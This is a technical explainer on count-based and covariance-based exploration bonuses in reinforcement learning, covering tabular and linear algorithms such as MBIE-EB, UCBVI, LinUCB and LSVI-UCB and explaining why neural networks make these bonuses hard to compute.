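# Count-based and covariance-based exploration bonuses in deep reinforcement learning: why neural networks make them hard to compute, and the workarounds

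## How exploration bonuses are computed in tables and linear models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it can miss a good action forever if it never tries it. One remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra amount added to the reward or estimated value of an action that the agent knows little about. The bonus makes the agent more likely to try unfamiliar actions, and it shrinks as the agent collects data on them.

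In problems small enough for a table to hold an entry for every state and action, the agent computes the bonus from visit counts. In larger problems with a linear structure, it uses a d-by-d covariance matrix instead, where d is the number of features. Both calculations are exact, and both come with proofs about how much reward the agent loses while it learns. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table or linear formula with a neural network, which doesn't directly provide useful counts or an equivalent covariance matrix, so many of its exploration bonuses are attempts to approximate them.

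### The learning problem

At each time step the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. It receives a reward r, which most analyses scale to lie between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state s′. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy π assigns an action to each state. Some analyses divide time into episodes of H steps and add up the rewards in each. Others let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that the total stays finite.

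The central quantity is the action value Q(s,a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The value of a state, V(s), is the same total for the action that the policy picks there. For the best possible policy the action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,a′)

The sum is over next states s′, weighted by their probabilities P, and the maximum is over next actions a′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The Bellman update computes the right side of the equation from the current estimates of Q and assigns the result to the left side. Value iteration repeats this update for every state and action. With a known model, it converges to Q\*, and the agent then only needs to pick the action with the highest Q in each state.

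The agent does not have the model, though, and acting on raw estimates can make it settle permanently on a worse action. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries each button once has a one-in-five chance of getting 0 from the better one. If it then always picks the button with the higher average, it never presses the better one again.

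The simplest fix is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1−ε and a random action with probability ε (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*). The agent then tries every action repeatedly, so its averages converge to the true values. But random actions rarely reach a reward that is many steps away. In a corridor of 20 steps with two actions at each step, where one wrong move sends the agent back to the start, purely random choices reach the far end about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) points out that undirected exploration of this kind may take exponentially long to learn.

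An optimistic agent assumes each uncertain option is as good as the data allow, and acts greedily on those inflated values. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain the reasoning with slot machines. The agent computes a confidence interval for each machine's mean payoff and plays the machine with the highest upper bound. That machine is close to the best if its interval is narrow, and if the interval is wide, the agent may lose some money on the play but learns more about the machine's payoff.

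Regret, the usual performance measure for a learning agent, is the total reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Over K episodes, regret is the sum of the differences V\*(s₁) − V^π(s₁), where s₁ is the first state of the episode and π is the policy the agent followed in it. An agent that settles on an inferior policy loses a fixed amount per episode, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T = KH. The optimistic algorithms in this section have regret that grows like √T, so their average loss per step falls towards zero. In the bounds, Õ(·) hides constants and logarithmic factors.

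### Bonuses from visit counts

The standard count bonus is β/√N(s,a), where the visit count N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and the constant β sets how strongly the agent explores.

The square root comes from the statistics of averages. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true mean is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed average, with probability at least 1−δ. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.43 after 10 observations, 0.21 after 40 and 0.14 after 100, so halving the uncertainty takes four times the data. Estimates of where an action leads improve at the same rate.

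Strehl and Littman built this margin into planning. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), keeps two things for every state-action pair: the average reward R̂(s,a), and the share P̂(s′|s,a) of visits that led to each next state. It then solves

Q̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) max Q̃(s′,a′) + β/√N(s,a)

This is the Bellman equation with estimates in place of the true quantities and the bonus as extra reward. Because the bonus is treated as reward, it propagates backwards through the values. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on a state-action pair three steps away adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the value of the action that leads towards it. The agent therefore plans routes to places it knows little about. In the corridor, it returns each time to the furthest point it has reached and tries the next untested move.

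The formula is undefined at N = 0, so MBIE-EB starts every state-action pair at 1/(1−γ), the largest possible discounted return when rewards are at most 1. A pair keeps that value until the agent tries it. This high initial estimate, called first-visit optimism, encourages the agent to try actions it has never taken.

How large must β be? Strehl and Littman use

β = (1/(1−γ)) √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)

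where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and m caps the visits per pair that the algorithm uses. With this β, Q̃ is never below Q\*, for any pair at any time, with probability at least 1−δ/2. From there they prove that MBIE-EB is "PAC-MDP" (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes). That is, with high probability its policy is within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps, of the order |S|²|A|/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) up to logarithms. The theorem puts no limit on when the bad steps happen. An agent may reach some corner of the state space very late and make its mistakes there.

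Every bound in this section uses a version of the following argument, given here for a one-step problem. If the estimates are optimistic, the reward the agent loses on a step is at most about twice the bonus of the action it took, since the estimate can be off by one bonus and the agent adds another. Leaving out the factor β, the bonuses over N visits to the same pair sum to 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is less than 2√N. For T steps over |S||A| pairs, this bound is largest when the visits are spread evenly, at 2√(|S||A|T). Multiplying by β, which has to be of order H when values run up to H, gives a regret bound of order H√(|S||A|T).

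Azar and colleagues proved this bound for episodes of many steps. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), works backwards from step H to step 1. At each step it adds the reward, the average estimated value of the next state and a bonus, then takes the smallest of this sum, H and its estimate from the previous episode. The simple version uses the bonus 7HL/√N, where L is a logarithmic term, and has regret Õ(H√(SAT)) for S states and A actions. The best earlier bound, Õ(HS√(AT)), was larger by a factor of √S because its proof bounded the error in the whole vector of S transition probabilities. Azar and colleagues bound only the error in the expected value of the next state, which is a single number.

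The paper's stronger result uses the variance of the next-state value. A bonus of 7HL/√N allows for next-state values anywhere between 0 and H, but these values are often close together, so an error in the estimated transition probabilities has little effect. The refined bonus has the leading term √(8L·Var/N), where Var is the variance of the estimated next-state values under the observed transitions, plus a term that shrinks as 1/N and a correction for using estimated values instead of true ones. Summed over an episode, the true next-state variances cannot exceed the variance of the episode's total reward, so the errors accumulate as √H rather than H. Regret falls to Õ(√(HSAT)) once T is at least H³S³A (and SA at least H), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

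The constants in these formulas affect performance in practice, although asymptotic notation hides them. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, showed that 2HL/√N is enough where the original analysis had 7HL/√N, and shrank the leading term of the variance bonus by a factor of √2. They tested the smaller variance bonus on RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the reward. With five states and ten-step episodes, it cut regret by a factor of 1.87. MVP, a newer algorithm whose bound is optimal for every T, not just large T, had much larger constants, and its regret was still growing linearly when the test ended.

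Even the tightened Hoeffding bonus is very large. With five states, two actions, ten-step episodes, a million steps and δ = 0.05, the bonus 2HL/√N exceeds H, the largest value any action can have, until a state-action pair has about 2,100 visits. With the original constant, it exceeds H until the pair has about 21,000. Until then, the pair's estimate stays at the cap of H, so all pairs with bonuses that large look equally good. Anyone who uses a count bonus in practice therefore tunes β instead of taking it from the proof.

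### Why a bonus of 1/N can explore too little

An agent wastes less time on known actions if its bonus shrinks faster. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) proposed the bonus β/(1+N), where N is the visit count plus the prior counts of a Dirichlet posterior (a probability distribution over the next-state probabilities). Over 10,000 visits to one state-action pair, the terms 1/√n add up to about 198, while the terms 1/n add up to about 10.

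With β = 2H², BEB (Bayesian exploration bonus) performs within ε of the optimal Bayesian policy on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Comparable PAC-MDP bounds were about S²AH⁶/ε³. However, the optimal Bayesian policy makes the best trade-off between exploration and reward for a given prior and a limited horizon, so it can reasonably stop exploring before it has found the best action.

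Kolter and Ng also proved that any algorithm with a bonus no larger than β/Nᵖ, with p above 1/2, can follow an inferior policy for an unlimited number of steps. Their proof uses two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. Button B gives a fixed, known reward slightly below 3/4, so A is better on average. After n presses, the average reward from A has a standard deviation of 0.433/√n, which is 0.043 at n = 100. A bonus of 1/√n is 0.1 at that point, so A's average must fall more than two standard deviations below 3/4 to cancel it. If the bonus is 1/n, it is only 0.01, and a shortfall of a quarter of a standard deviation is enough.

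Once the average for A plus its bonus falls below the payoff of B, the agent switches to B. It learns nothing more about A, the count for A stays where it is, and so does the bonus. Kolter and Ng show that this happens with probability above 0.15, for any β, if the gap between the buttons is small enough. With β = 1 and p = 1 the calculation calls for about 21 presses and a gap of roughly 0.05. (The logarithm inside the theoretical β for a 1/√N bonus is there to cover the rarer runs of bad luck that a long experiment will contain.)

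That is a worst case. In the same paper, Kolter and Ng also compared BEB and MBIE-EB on a chain of five states, with a horizon of six steps and actions reversed a fifth of the time. They tuned β separately for each method and averaged 500 runs. BEB's greedier 1/N bonus earned more reward, and getting stuck was not a serious problem. Its best β was 2.5, while their theorem requires 72. The 1/N bonus can therefore be a sensible choice when a near-optimal policy is good enough, but it does not guarantee that the agent will find the best one.

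The 1/N term in UCBVI's variance bonus is consistent with the theorem. The leading 1/√N term disappears only when the next-state values do not vary, and then there is no sampling error for the bonus to cover.

### Features and the elliptical bonus

Counts treat all state-action pairs as unrelated, so a thousand visits to one pair do not reduce the bonus for a nearly identical pair. When pairs share properties, a feature vector φ of d numbers can describe each pair, and what the agent learns about one then carries over to others with similar features.

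Li and colleagues used this idea to choose news articles for visitors to the Yahoo! front page. Their problem is a contextual bandit: the agent sees features of the visitor and the articles, picks an article, collects a click or no click, and starts afresh with the next visitor, so there is no next state to plan for. Their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that the expected reward is linear in the features, φᵀw for some unknown weight vector w. It estimates w by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

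Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ,  ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φr

Both sums run over past observations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the size of the penalty (LinUCB sets it to 1, and in its basic form keeps a separate matrix for each article). Λ is the covariance matrix, although strictly it is an unnormalised and regularised one. LinUCB then picks the article with the highest value of

φᵀŵ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The term β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is called the elliptical bonus. Hu, Chen and Huang (2022) explain the geometry behind the name in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The weight vectors w that remain plausible given the data satisfy (w−ŵ)ᵀΛ(w−ŵ) ≤ β², which defines an ellipsoid around ŵ. The ellipsoid is narrower in feature directions with more observations. An optimistic agent values an action at the largest φᵀw in the ellipsoid, which is φᵀŵ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

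Li and colleagues note that ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which w has a Gaussian posterior with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹. The square root is then the posterior standard deviation of the expected reward, and β is the number of standard deviations the agent adds.

The formula β = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), which gives about 2.4 at δ = 0.05, assumes that the payoffs are independent once the features are fixed. An agent that chooses its actions based on earlier payoffs breaks that assumption. *Self-normalised* bounds handle this case, and *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) uses them to derive confidence sets that hold for data collected online. *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states that LinUCB's regret is Õ(d√T) with a suitable β. On a log of more than 33 million Yahoo! events,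 LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm without features, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer.

For example, suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the agent makes nine visits, all with φ = (1,0). Each visit adds 1 to the top left entry of Λ and leaves the other entries unchanged, so Λ = diag(10,1) and Λ⁻¹ = diag(0.1,1). For φ = (1,0), √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is √0.1, or about 0.316. For (0,1), a direction with no data, it is 1. For (0.6,0.8), it is √(0.36×0.1 + 0.64×1) = √0.676, or about 0.822. The agent has never visited (0.6,0.8) either, but its bonus is smaller than that of (0,1) because part of the vector lies along (1,0), which the agent has visited nine times.

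The reciprocal of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ works as an effective visit count. In the example, it is 10 for (1,0), from nine visits plus the 1 that λ contributes. It is 1 for (0,1), which comes entirely from λ, and about 1.5 for (0.6,0.8).

Ordinary counts are a special case. Give each state-action pair its own coordinate, so that d = SA and φ(s,a) is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of that pair and 0 everywhere else. Every visit then adds 1 to a single entry on the diagonal of Λ. The matrix stays diagonal, the entry for (s,a) is N(s,a) + λ, and the elliptical bonus is

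β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) = β/√(N(s,a) + λ)

When each state-action pair has its own one-hot feature vector, the elliptical bonus equals the count bonus with λ added to each visit count, which also avoids division by zero for an untried pair. The bonus distinguishes pairs only as well as their features do, so two pairs with identical features share one count, and a visit to either lowers the bonus of both.

Some methods use the square of the elliptical bonus. With one-hot features and β = 1, the square is 1/(N+λ). Kolter and Ng proved that exploration can stop too early when a bonus shrinks at this rate.

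### Updating the matrix one visit at a time

The bonus needs Λ⁻¹, and inverting a d-by-d matrix from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations. Doing that after every step would be slow. But a single visit changes Λ only by φφᵀ, a matrix of rank one, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly from the old one:

(Λ + φφᵀ)⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹ − (Λ⁻¹φ)(Λ⁻¹φ)ᵀ / (1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The agent first multiplies Λ⁻¹ by φ, which takes d² multiplications. It takes the inner product of the resulting vector with φ to get the denominator. It then forms the outer product of the vector with itself, which takes another d² multiplications, divides this by the denominator, and subtracts it from Λ⁻¹. For d = 1,000, the update takes a few million operations, compared with about a billion for a fresh inversion. Computing the bonus of one action also takes about d² operations, so LinUCB's running time per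 step is proportional to d² times the number of available actions. For busy systems, Li and colleagues suggest adding φφᵀ to Λ at every step but recomputing the inverse only occasionally.

Suppose the agent in the example above now makes one visit with φ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Λ⁻¹φ = (0.06, 0.8), the denominator is 1.676, and the bonuses (with β = 1) change as follows.

| Feature vector | Before the visit | After the visit |
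|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| (0,1) | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| (0.6,0.8) | 0.822 | 0.635 |

The bonus for (0,1) falls by a fifth even though the agent still has not visited it. The bonus for (1,0) barely changes, because one more partial observation adds little to nine full ones.

### From single choices to whole episodes: LSVI-UCB

LinUCB deals with immediate rewards. In full reinforcement learning, the agent must predict action values, which depend on what it will do later. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019) extended the elliptical bonus to action values in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, using least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB).

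They assume a linear MDP. At each step h of the episode there are an unknown vector θₕ and unknown measures μₕ over states such that

rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ,  Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′)

The features φ are known and fixed. Because the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in φ, φ(s,a) factors out of the Bellman equation, giving Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ(θₕ + Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′)). The action values of every policy are therefore linear in φ, and linear regression can estimate them without a table of states.

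Before each episode, LSVI-UCB works backward from step h = H to step h = 1 and does the following at each step.

1. It forms Λₕ = λI + Σ φφᵀ from the features of the state-action pairs that the agent met at step h of all earlier episodes.
2. For each of those earlier visits it computes a regression target: the reward received, plus the highest Qₕ₊₁ among the actions available in the state that followed. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so Q at step H+1 is zero.
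3. It fits the weights by ridge regression, wₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ φ·target.
4. It sets Qₕ(s,a) to φᵀwₕ + β√(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ), or to H if that is smaller.

The agent then plays the episode from the first step, taking the action with the highest Qₕ at each step h. As in MBIE-EB, bonuses at later steps affect earlier decisions, here because the targets for step h are computed from Qₕ₊₁, which includes its bonus.

With λ = 1 and β of order dH (times a logarithmic factor), Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is Õ(√(d³H³T)), where T is the total number of steps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Much as with counts, it comes from adding up the bonuses. By a standard lemma, if features have length at most 1, the values of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ that the agent encounters at one step h over K episodes sum to at most about 2d·ln(1+K/d). Their square roots then sum to at most about √(dK), ignoring logarithms.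 Each episode has H steps and each bonus carries a factor β ≈ dH, so the total is about dH·H·√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K), which equals √(d³H³T) because T = KH.

The same result implies that about d³H⁴/ε² steps suffice to find a policy within ε of the best. With ten features, ten-step episodes and ε = 1 (out of a possible return of 10), that is ten million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. One-hot features turn a table into a linear MDP with d = SA. The bound then becomes √(S³A³H³T), which is larger by a factor of SA√H than what the best tabular algorithms achieve in the same setting.

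Hu and colleagues trace the excess to β. The bonus allows for the full range of possible values and ignores their variance, which adds a factor of √H. The regression targets also come from the same data as the regression, so the usual confidence bound does not apply. The proof therefore covers every value function that the algorithm might produce, which adds a factor of √d. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed both factors in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*. Their LSVI-UCB++ weights each observation in the regression by the inverse of its estimated variance, much as UCBVI brought variance into the count bonus. It also recomputes its value functions only when the determinant of some Λₕ has doubled. The regret is Õ(d√(H³K)), or equivalently Õ(dH√T), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. Hu and colleagues had published the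 same rate earlier in 2022, but their proof contained an error. In their corrected version, they credit He and colleagues and another group with the first valid result.

### What the exact versions need

Visit counts are useful only if states recur, and in a video game where the state is the screen image, few do. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, observe that the visit count N is then almost always zero, so a new room gets the same bonus as a familiar one with a few pixels changed. They propose the pseudo-count, an estimate to use in place of the visit count.

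The elliptical bonus does not need states to repeat, but it does need fixed features that suit the problem. Jin and colleagues show that if rewards and transition probabilities are only within ζ of linear, the regret of LSVI-UCB, with β adjusted for the error, gains a term of order ζdHT. This term grows in proportion to T, so more data do not remove it. They also show that the linear assumption is hard to weaken, because under mild conditions the Bellman update keeps linear value functions linear for every policy only if the transitions are linear in φ.

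Both methods also depend on keeping exact totals. Each adds every visit to N or Λ once, with full weight, and never removes it, so the totals don't depend on the order of the visits. LSVI-UCB must also keep its past transitions, because its targets change whenever Qₕ₊₁ changes. It goes back over all of them before each episode, and this recomputation dominates its running time of order d²AKT. Λ doesn't need to be recomputed, because a vector φ added in the first episode still describes that visit correctly in the last. Ash and colleagues point out that when the features come from a network that is still learning, the agent would have to store all its experience and constantly rebuild and invert the matrix.

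## What fails when a neural network replaces the table or the fixed features

A deep reinforcement learning agent stores its value estimates in the weights of a neural network. The network takes in the state, such as a screen image, passes it through several layers and outputs a value for each action. Each gradient step adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error between these outputs and targets computed from stored experience. In most of these networks, the output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so those activations seem to provide the feature vector φ that the elliptical bonus needs.

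This goes wrong for several reasons. Some have to do with memory and computing time, and others would remain on an infinitely fast computer.

### Exact states almost never recur

Screen images rarely repeat exactly, so visit counts in a video game stay near zero. Board games have the same problem. Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020) put the number of states in Go at 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*. With that many states, a regret bound of order √(HSAT) is far larger than T for any run that could finish, so the bound guarantees nothing.

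Nearly all visit counts are 0 or 1, so the bonus is almost constant and doesn't steer the agent toward any particular states. In a game that ends when the agent dies, a constant bonus per step still rewards staying alive, which is easy to mistake for exploration.

How badly counting fails depends on what the agent counts. When a language model writes an answer, the state is all the text so far. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, rule out counting these states because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. But they found that the models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per maths question on average, even over many samples. Final answers recur, so the agent can count them, although different lines of reasoning that end in the same answer share one count.

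### One gradient step changes many estimates

In a table, an update to one state leaves all the others alone. In a network, states share weights. If the network has output f, a gradient step of size η that corrects an error at state A changes the output at another state B by about

η × error × ∇f(A)ᵀ∇f(B)

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In a linear model, ∇f is just φ. With η = 0.1, an error of 1, φ(A) = (1,0) and φ(B) = (0.6,0.8), the estimate at A moves by 0.1 and the estimate at B by 0.06. The covariance matrix accounts for this overlap exactly, because the features stay fixed. In a network the derivatives change with every step, so the effect of A on B changes too.

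As a result, the network does not record how much data supports its estimate at B. The estimate may be good because the agent has visited B often, because B resembles A, or by luck. It can also get worse without any change in B's visit count, because a network that trains on new data tends to lose what it learned from old data (*catastrophic forgetting*).

Song and colleagues measured a case of this while training two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths questions. On questions that a model had never answered correctly, it gave fewer distinct answers than the original model did with the same number of samples. Those questions contribute no gradient, so if questions were independent, like entries in a table, the model's answers to them would not have changed. They changed because training on the solved questions also narrowed the model's answers to the unsolved ones.

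A value network's estimates drift in states the agent hasn't visited for a long time. The high initial value that makes a tabular agent optimistic about actions it hasn't tried can therefore be lost before the agent tries them, and *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward bonuses do not restore it.

One attempt to estimate a network's uncertainty uses dropout, which switches off random units and treats the spread of the resulting outputs as uncertainty. Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, cite earlier findings that this spread does not shrink properly as data accumulate, and that exploration based on it works poorly in practice. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several sources of error in uncertainty estimates, including limited network capacity and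 targets that the network itself helps to compute, but reports that even biased estimates help exploration.

### Features move during training

The matrix Λ sums φφᵀ over visits, using the features φ computed at the time of each visit. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) point out in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* that the activations of the last hidden layer change after every optimisation step, so the older terms in Λ use features that the network no longer produces for those states.

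In the earlier example, nine visits to a state with φ = (1,0) gave Λ = diag(10,1). Suppose training then changes that state's features to (0,1). With the old matrix, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) = 1, the value for a direction with no data. Recomputing the matrix with the new features gives Λ = diag(1,10) and a value of 0.316. The old matrix therefore makes the bonus more than three times too large for a state the agent has already visited nine times.

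A bonus that is too low is worse than one that is too high. If training moves the features of an unvisited state to (1,0), the old matrix gives that state a bonus of 0.316, while the recomputed matrix gives it 1. The agent then has little reason to visit the state, so it may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. In the logs, the bonus of a familiar state jumps up or down without a new visit, typically just after a burst of training.

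Clearing the matrix whenever the network changes resets Λ to λI, so the agent starts exploring from scratch. Ash and colleagues noted that rebuilding it from all the stored experience is slow. With a million stored visits and 512 features, one recomputation takes a million passes through the network and about 262 billion multiplications, and the next gradient step makes the result outdated. Nabati and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly when researchers limited the memory to save space.

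Sometimes the old matrix can be translated to fit the new features. If training maps every old feature vector to a new one by the same invertible matrix M, so that φ_new = Mφ_old, then replacing Λ with MΛMᵀ gives every state exactly the bonus it had before. In the example, if training only swapped the two coordinates of every state, swapping the two diagonal entries of Λ would restore the bonuses. Zahavy and Mannor derive an exact translation under conditions of this kind, which they admit may be too strong to be realistic. When the conditions don't hold, their method solves a semidefinite program (an optimisation problem over matrices) to find the matrix that best preserves the old uncertainties of the states still in memory. Nabati and colleagues replaced the exact solution of this program with gradient steps, which need less computation. Neither version can check whether the uncertainties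 are preserved for states that have already left the memory.

In theory, an extremely wide network largely avoids feature drift, because its weights and features barely move from their starting values. Nabati and colleagues cite a regret bound of Õ(√T) for such networks, but they also cite evidence that the features of standard networks do drift.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids the problem by taking its features from the last layer of a frozen network. E3B, the method of *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), instead starts a new matrix in every episode, so old features don't accumulate. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses the same reset. The drawback of resetting is that the agent forgets between episodes which states it has already seen.

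### The matrix can be too large to store

Instead of the last layer's activations, φ could be the gradient ∇f from the formula for the gradient step. It has one entry for every weight and describes how the network's output responds to a small change in each one. The ensemble method of Ash and colleagues can use such features. But a covariance matrix has d² entries, so a network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, would need a matrix with 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. A Sherman-Morrison update would also take on the order of 10¹² operations per visit.

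The covariance matrix for a last layer with 512 units has only 512² = 262,144 entries, which take up about 1 megabyte. Linear methods are also reliable at this size, since Nabati and colleagues put the practical limit at around 1,000 features, beyond which numerical problems arise.

The smaller matrix measures uncertainty about the final weights only, and treats all the earlier layers as known and correct. If those layers give a new room nearly the same activations as an old one, the new room gets a similarly low bonus. This is most likely early in training, when exploration matters most. An agent that has not yet found any reward can fit its data by predicting zero everywhere, so nothing in that task forces the network to tell rooms apart. The bonus can also be too low when a new state barely activates the last layer. In that case φ is close to zero, and so is the bonus, however little the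 agent knows about the state.

Last-layer methods also need the target to be linear in the activations. Nabati and colleagues assume that this holds approximately for every representation the network passes through during training, each with its own weights. They say this assumption may be too strong in practice, although their method still works well on many problems. One way to look for the problem is to check whether the bonuses of two states that a person would call different always rise and fall together.

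### The guarantee behind β no longer holds

Even when the features are fixed and the matrix fits in memory, the bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is only as reliable as the confidence bound used to set β. That bound assumes that ŵ is the exact solution of the ridge regression and that the true target is linear in φ. A network trained by gradient steps on small batches satisfies neither condition.

The guarantee for LSVI-UCB can break even without a neural network, as Golowich and Moitra (2024) show in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*. The algorithm's regression targets at step h contain the bonus from step h+1, which is not a linear function of the features. This does no harm in a linear MDP, because the expected next-step value of *any* function is linear in φ. Golowich and Moitra relax this assumption slightly, requiring it only for values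 that are themselves linear (*linear Bellman completeness*). They construct an example under this weaker assumption where the targets are no longer linear, so a linear regression can't represent them.

A bonus whose expected value at the next step stays linear fixes this, but the number of samples and the computing time then grow exponentially with the number of actions. If such a small change to the assumptions requires this much more data and computation, there is little reason to expect a value of β derived for linear models to suit a deep network. With the same β, an agent may explore far too long in one game and stop too early in another.

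### A bonus from functions that disagree

For function classes that are not linear, theorists replace the matrix with a more general definition of uncertainty. The agent starts with a class F of candidate functions, for example every network with a given architecture. It finds the candidate f̂ that fits the data best, then keeps all the candidates that are close to f̂ on the data:

Σ (f(s,a) − f̂(s,a))² ≤ β²

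The sum runs over past visits. The bonus for a pair (s,a), called its *width*, is the largest difference f(s,a) − f′(s,a) between any two functions f and f′ that the agent has kept because they fit the data. If all of these functions give the same value at (s,a), the width is zero, and a visit there would not help the agent distinguish between them.

The exact bonuses are special cases. In a table, functions can differ at one state-action pair and agree everywhere else, so a pair with N visits has a width of 2β/√N. For linear functions, the width is 2β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) with λ = 0. Both widths are twice the bonuses in the previous section because the width is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible values.

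Wang and colleagues replace the elliptical bonus with the width in an algorithm much like LSVI-UCB. They assume that F contains the Bellman update of every possible value function, and prove that regret grows like √T. They compute the width from a small sample of the most informative visits because a bonus that depended on every past visit would be too complex for the proof.

The factor in front of √T depends on the *eluder dimension* of F, which is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which no pair is predictable from those before it. A pair (s,a) is predictable from earlier pairs if any two functions in F that nearly agree on the earlier pairs also nearly agree at (s,a). The eluder dimension is at most SA for a table, and about d (times a logarithm) for linear functions with d features.

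### Why the maximisation is impractical for networks

The width used as the bonus has a closed form for linear functions, but with a network, computing each bonus requires solving a separate optimisation problem and checking every trial solution against the data. Even finding the best fit, f̂, is hard in principle, because fitting a network to near-minimal error is NP-hard.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried this with a small convolutional network in *Provable General Function Class Representation Learning in Multitask Bandits and MDPs*. In each round, the agent saw several images of handwritten digits and chose one, and its reward depended on the digit. After every round, the agent retrained the network for 200 passes over the data to get f̂. Then, for each image it could choose, it took 200 more gradient steps to maximize the predicted reward, with a penalty if the network's predictions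 on past data moved too far from those of f̂. The method had lower regret than ε-greedy exploration, even on a single task.

That result shows only that the idea can work on a toy problem. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the same procedure would take 3,600 gradient steps before every move, on top of the retraining. The search also loses the guarantee, because it explores only a small neighbourhood of f̂ and may miss the most optimistic function, which would make the bonus too small. Lu and colleagues could not compute the theoretical β for a network either, so they used a tuned formula with much smaller values. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) trains an ensemble of Q-networks when it moves from theory to implementation.

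### Obstacles that faster computers would not remove

In Golowich and Moitra's setting, linear Bellman completeness, computation is the only obstacle. An agent that searches over all plausible value functions and follows the most optimistic one needs only a polynomial number of samples, but the search is a non-convex problem with no known efficient solution.

Neural networks also pose a statistical obstacle. In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved that the eluder dimension of one-layer ReLU networks is at least of order (1/ε)^(d−1), where d is now the number of inputs and ε the required accuracy. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁹. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this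 result to a regret bound of the form √(eluder dimension × T). With ε = 1/T, the bound no longer grows more slowly than T, so it does not even show that the agent improves.

Dong and colleagues prove two further results, which show that the upper bound is useless because the problem is hard, not because the proof is weak. In one, the reward is ReLU(θᵀa − 0.9), where the action a and the unknown θ are vectors of length 1. With 20 dimensions, only about one action in 70 million earns a reward. The rest all earn zero, so trying them doesn't show which direction is better. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to find the best action.

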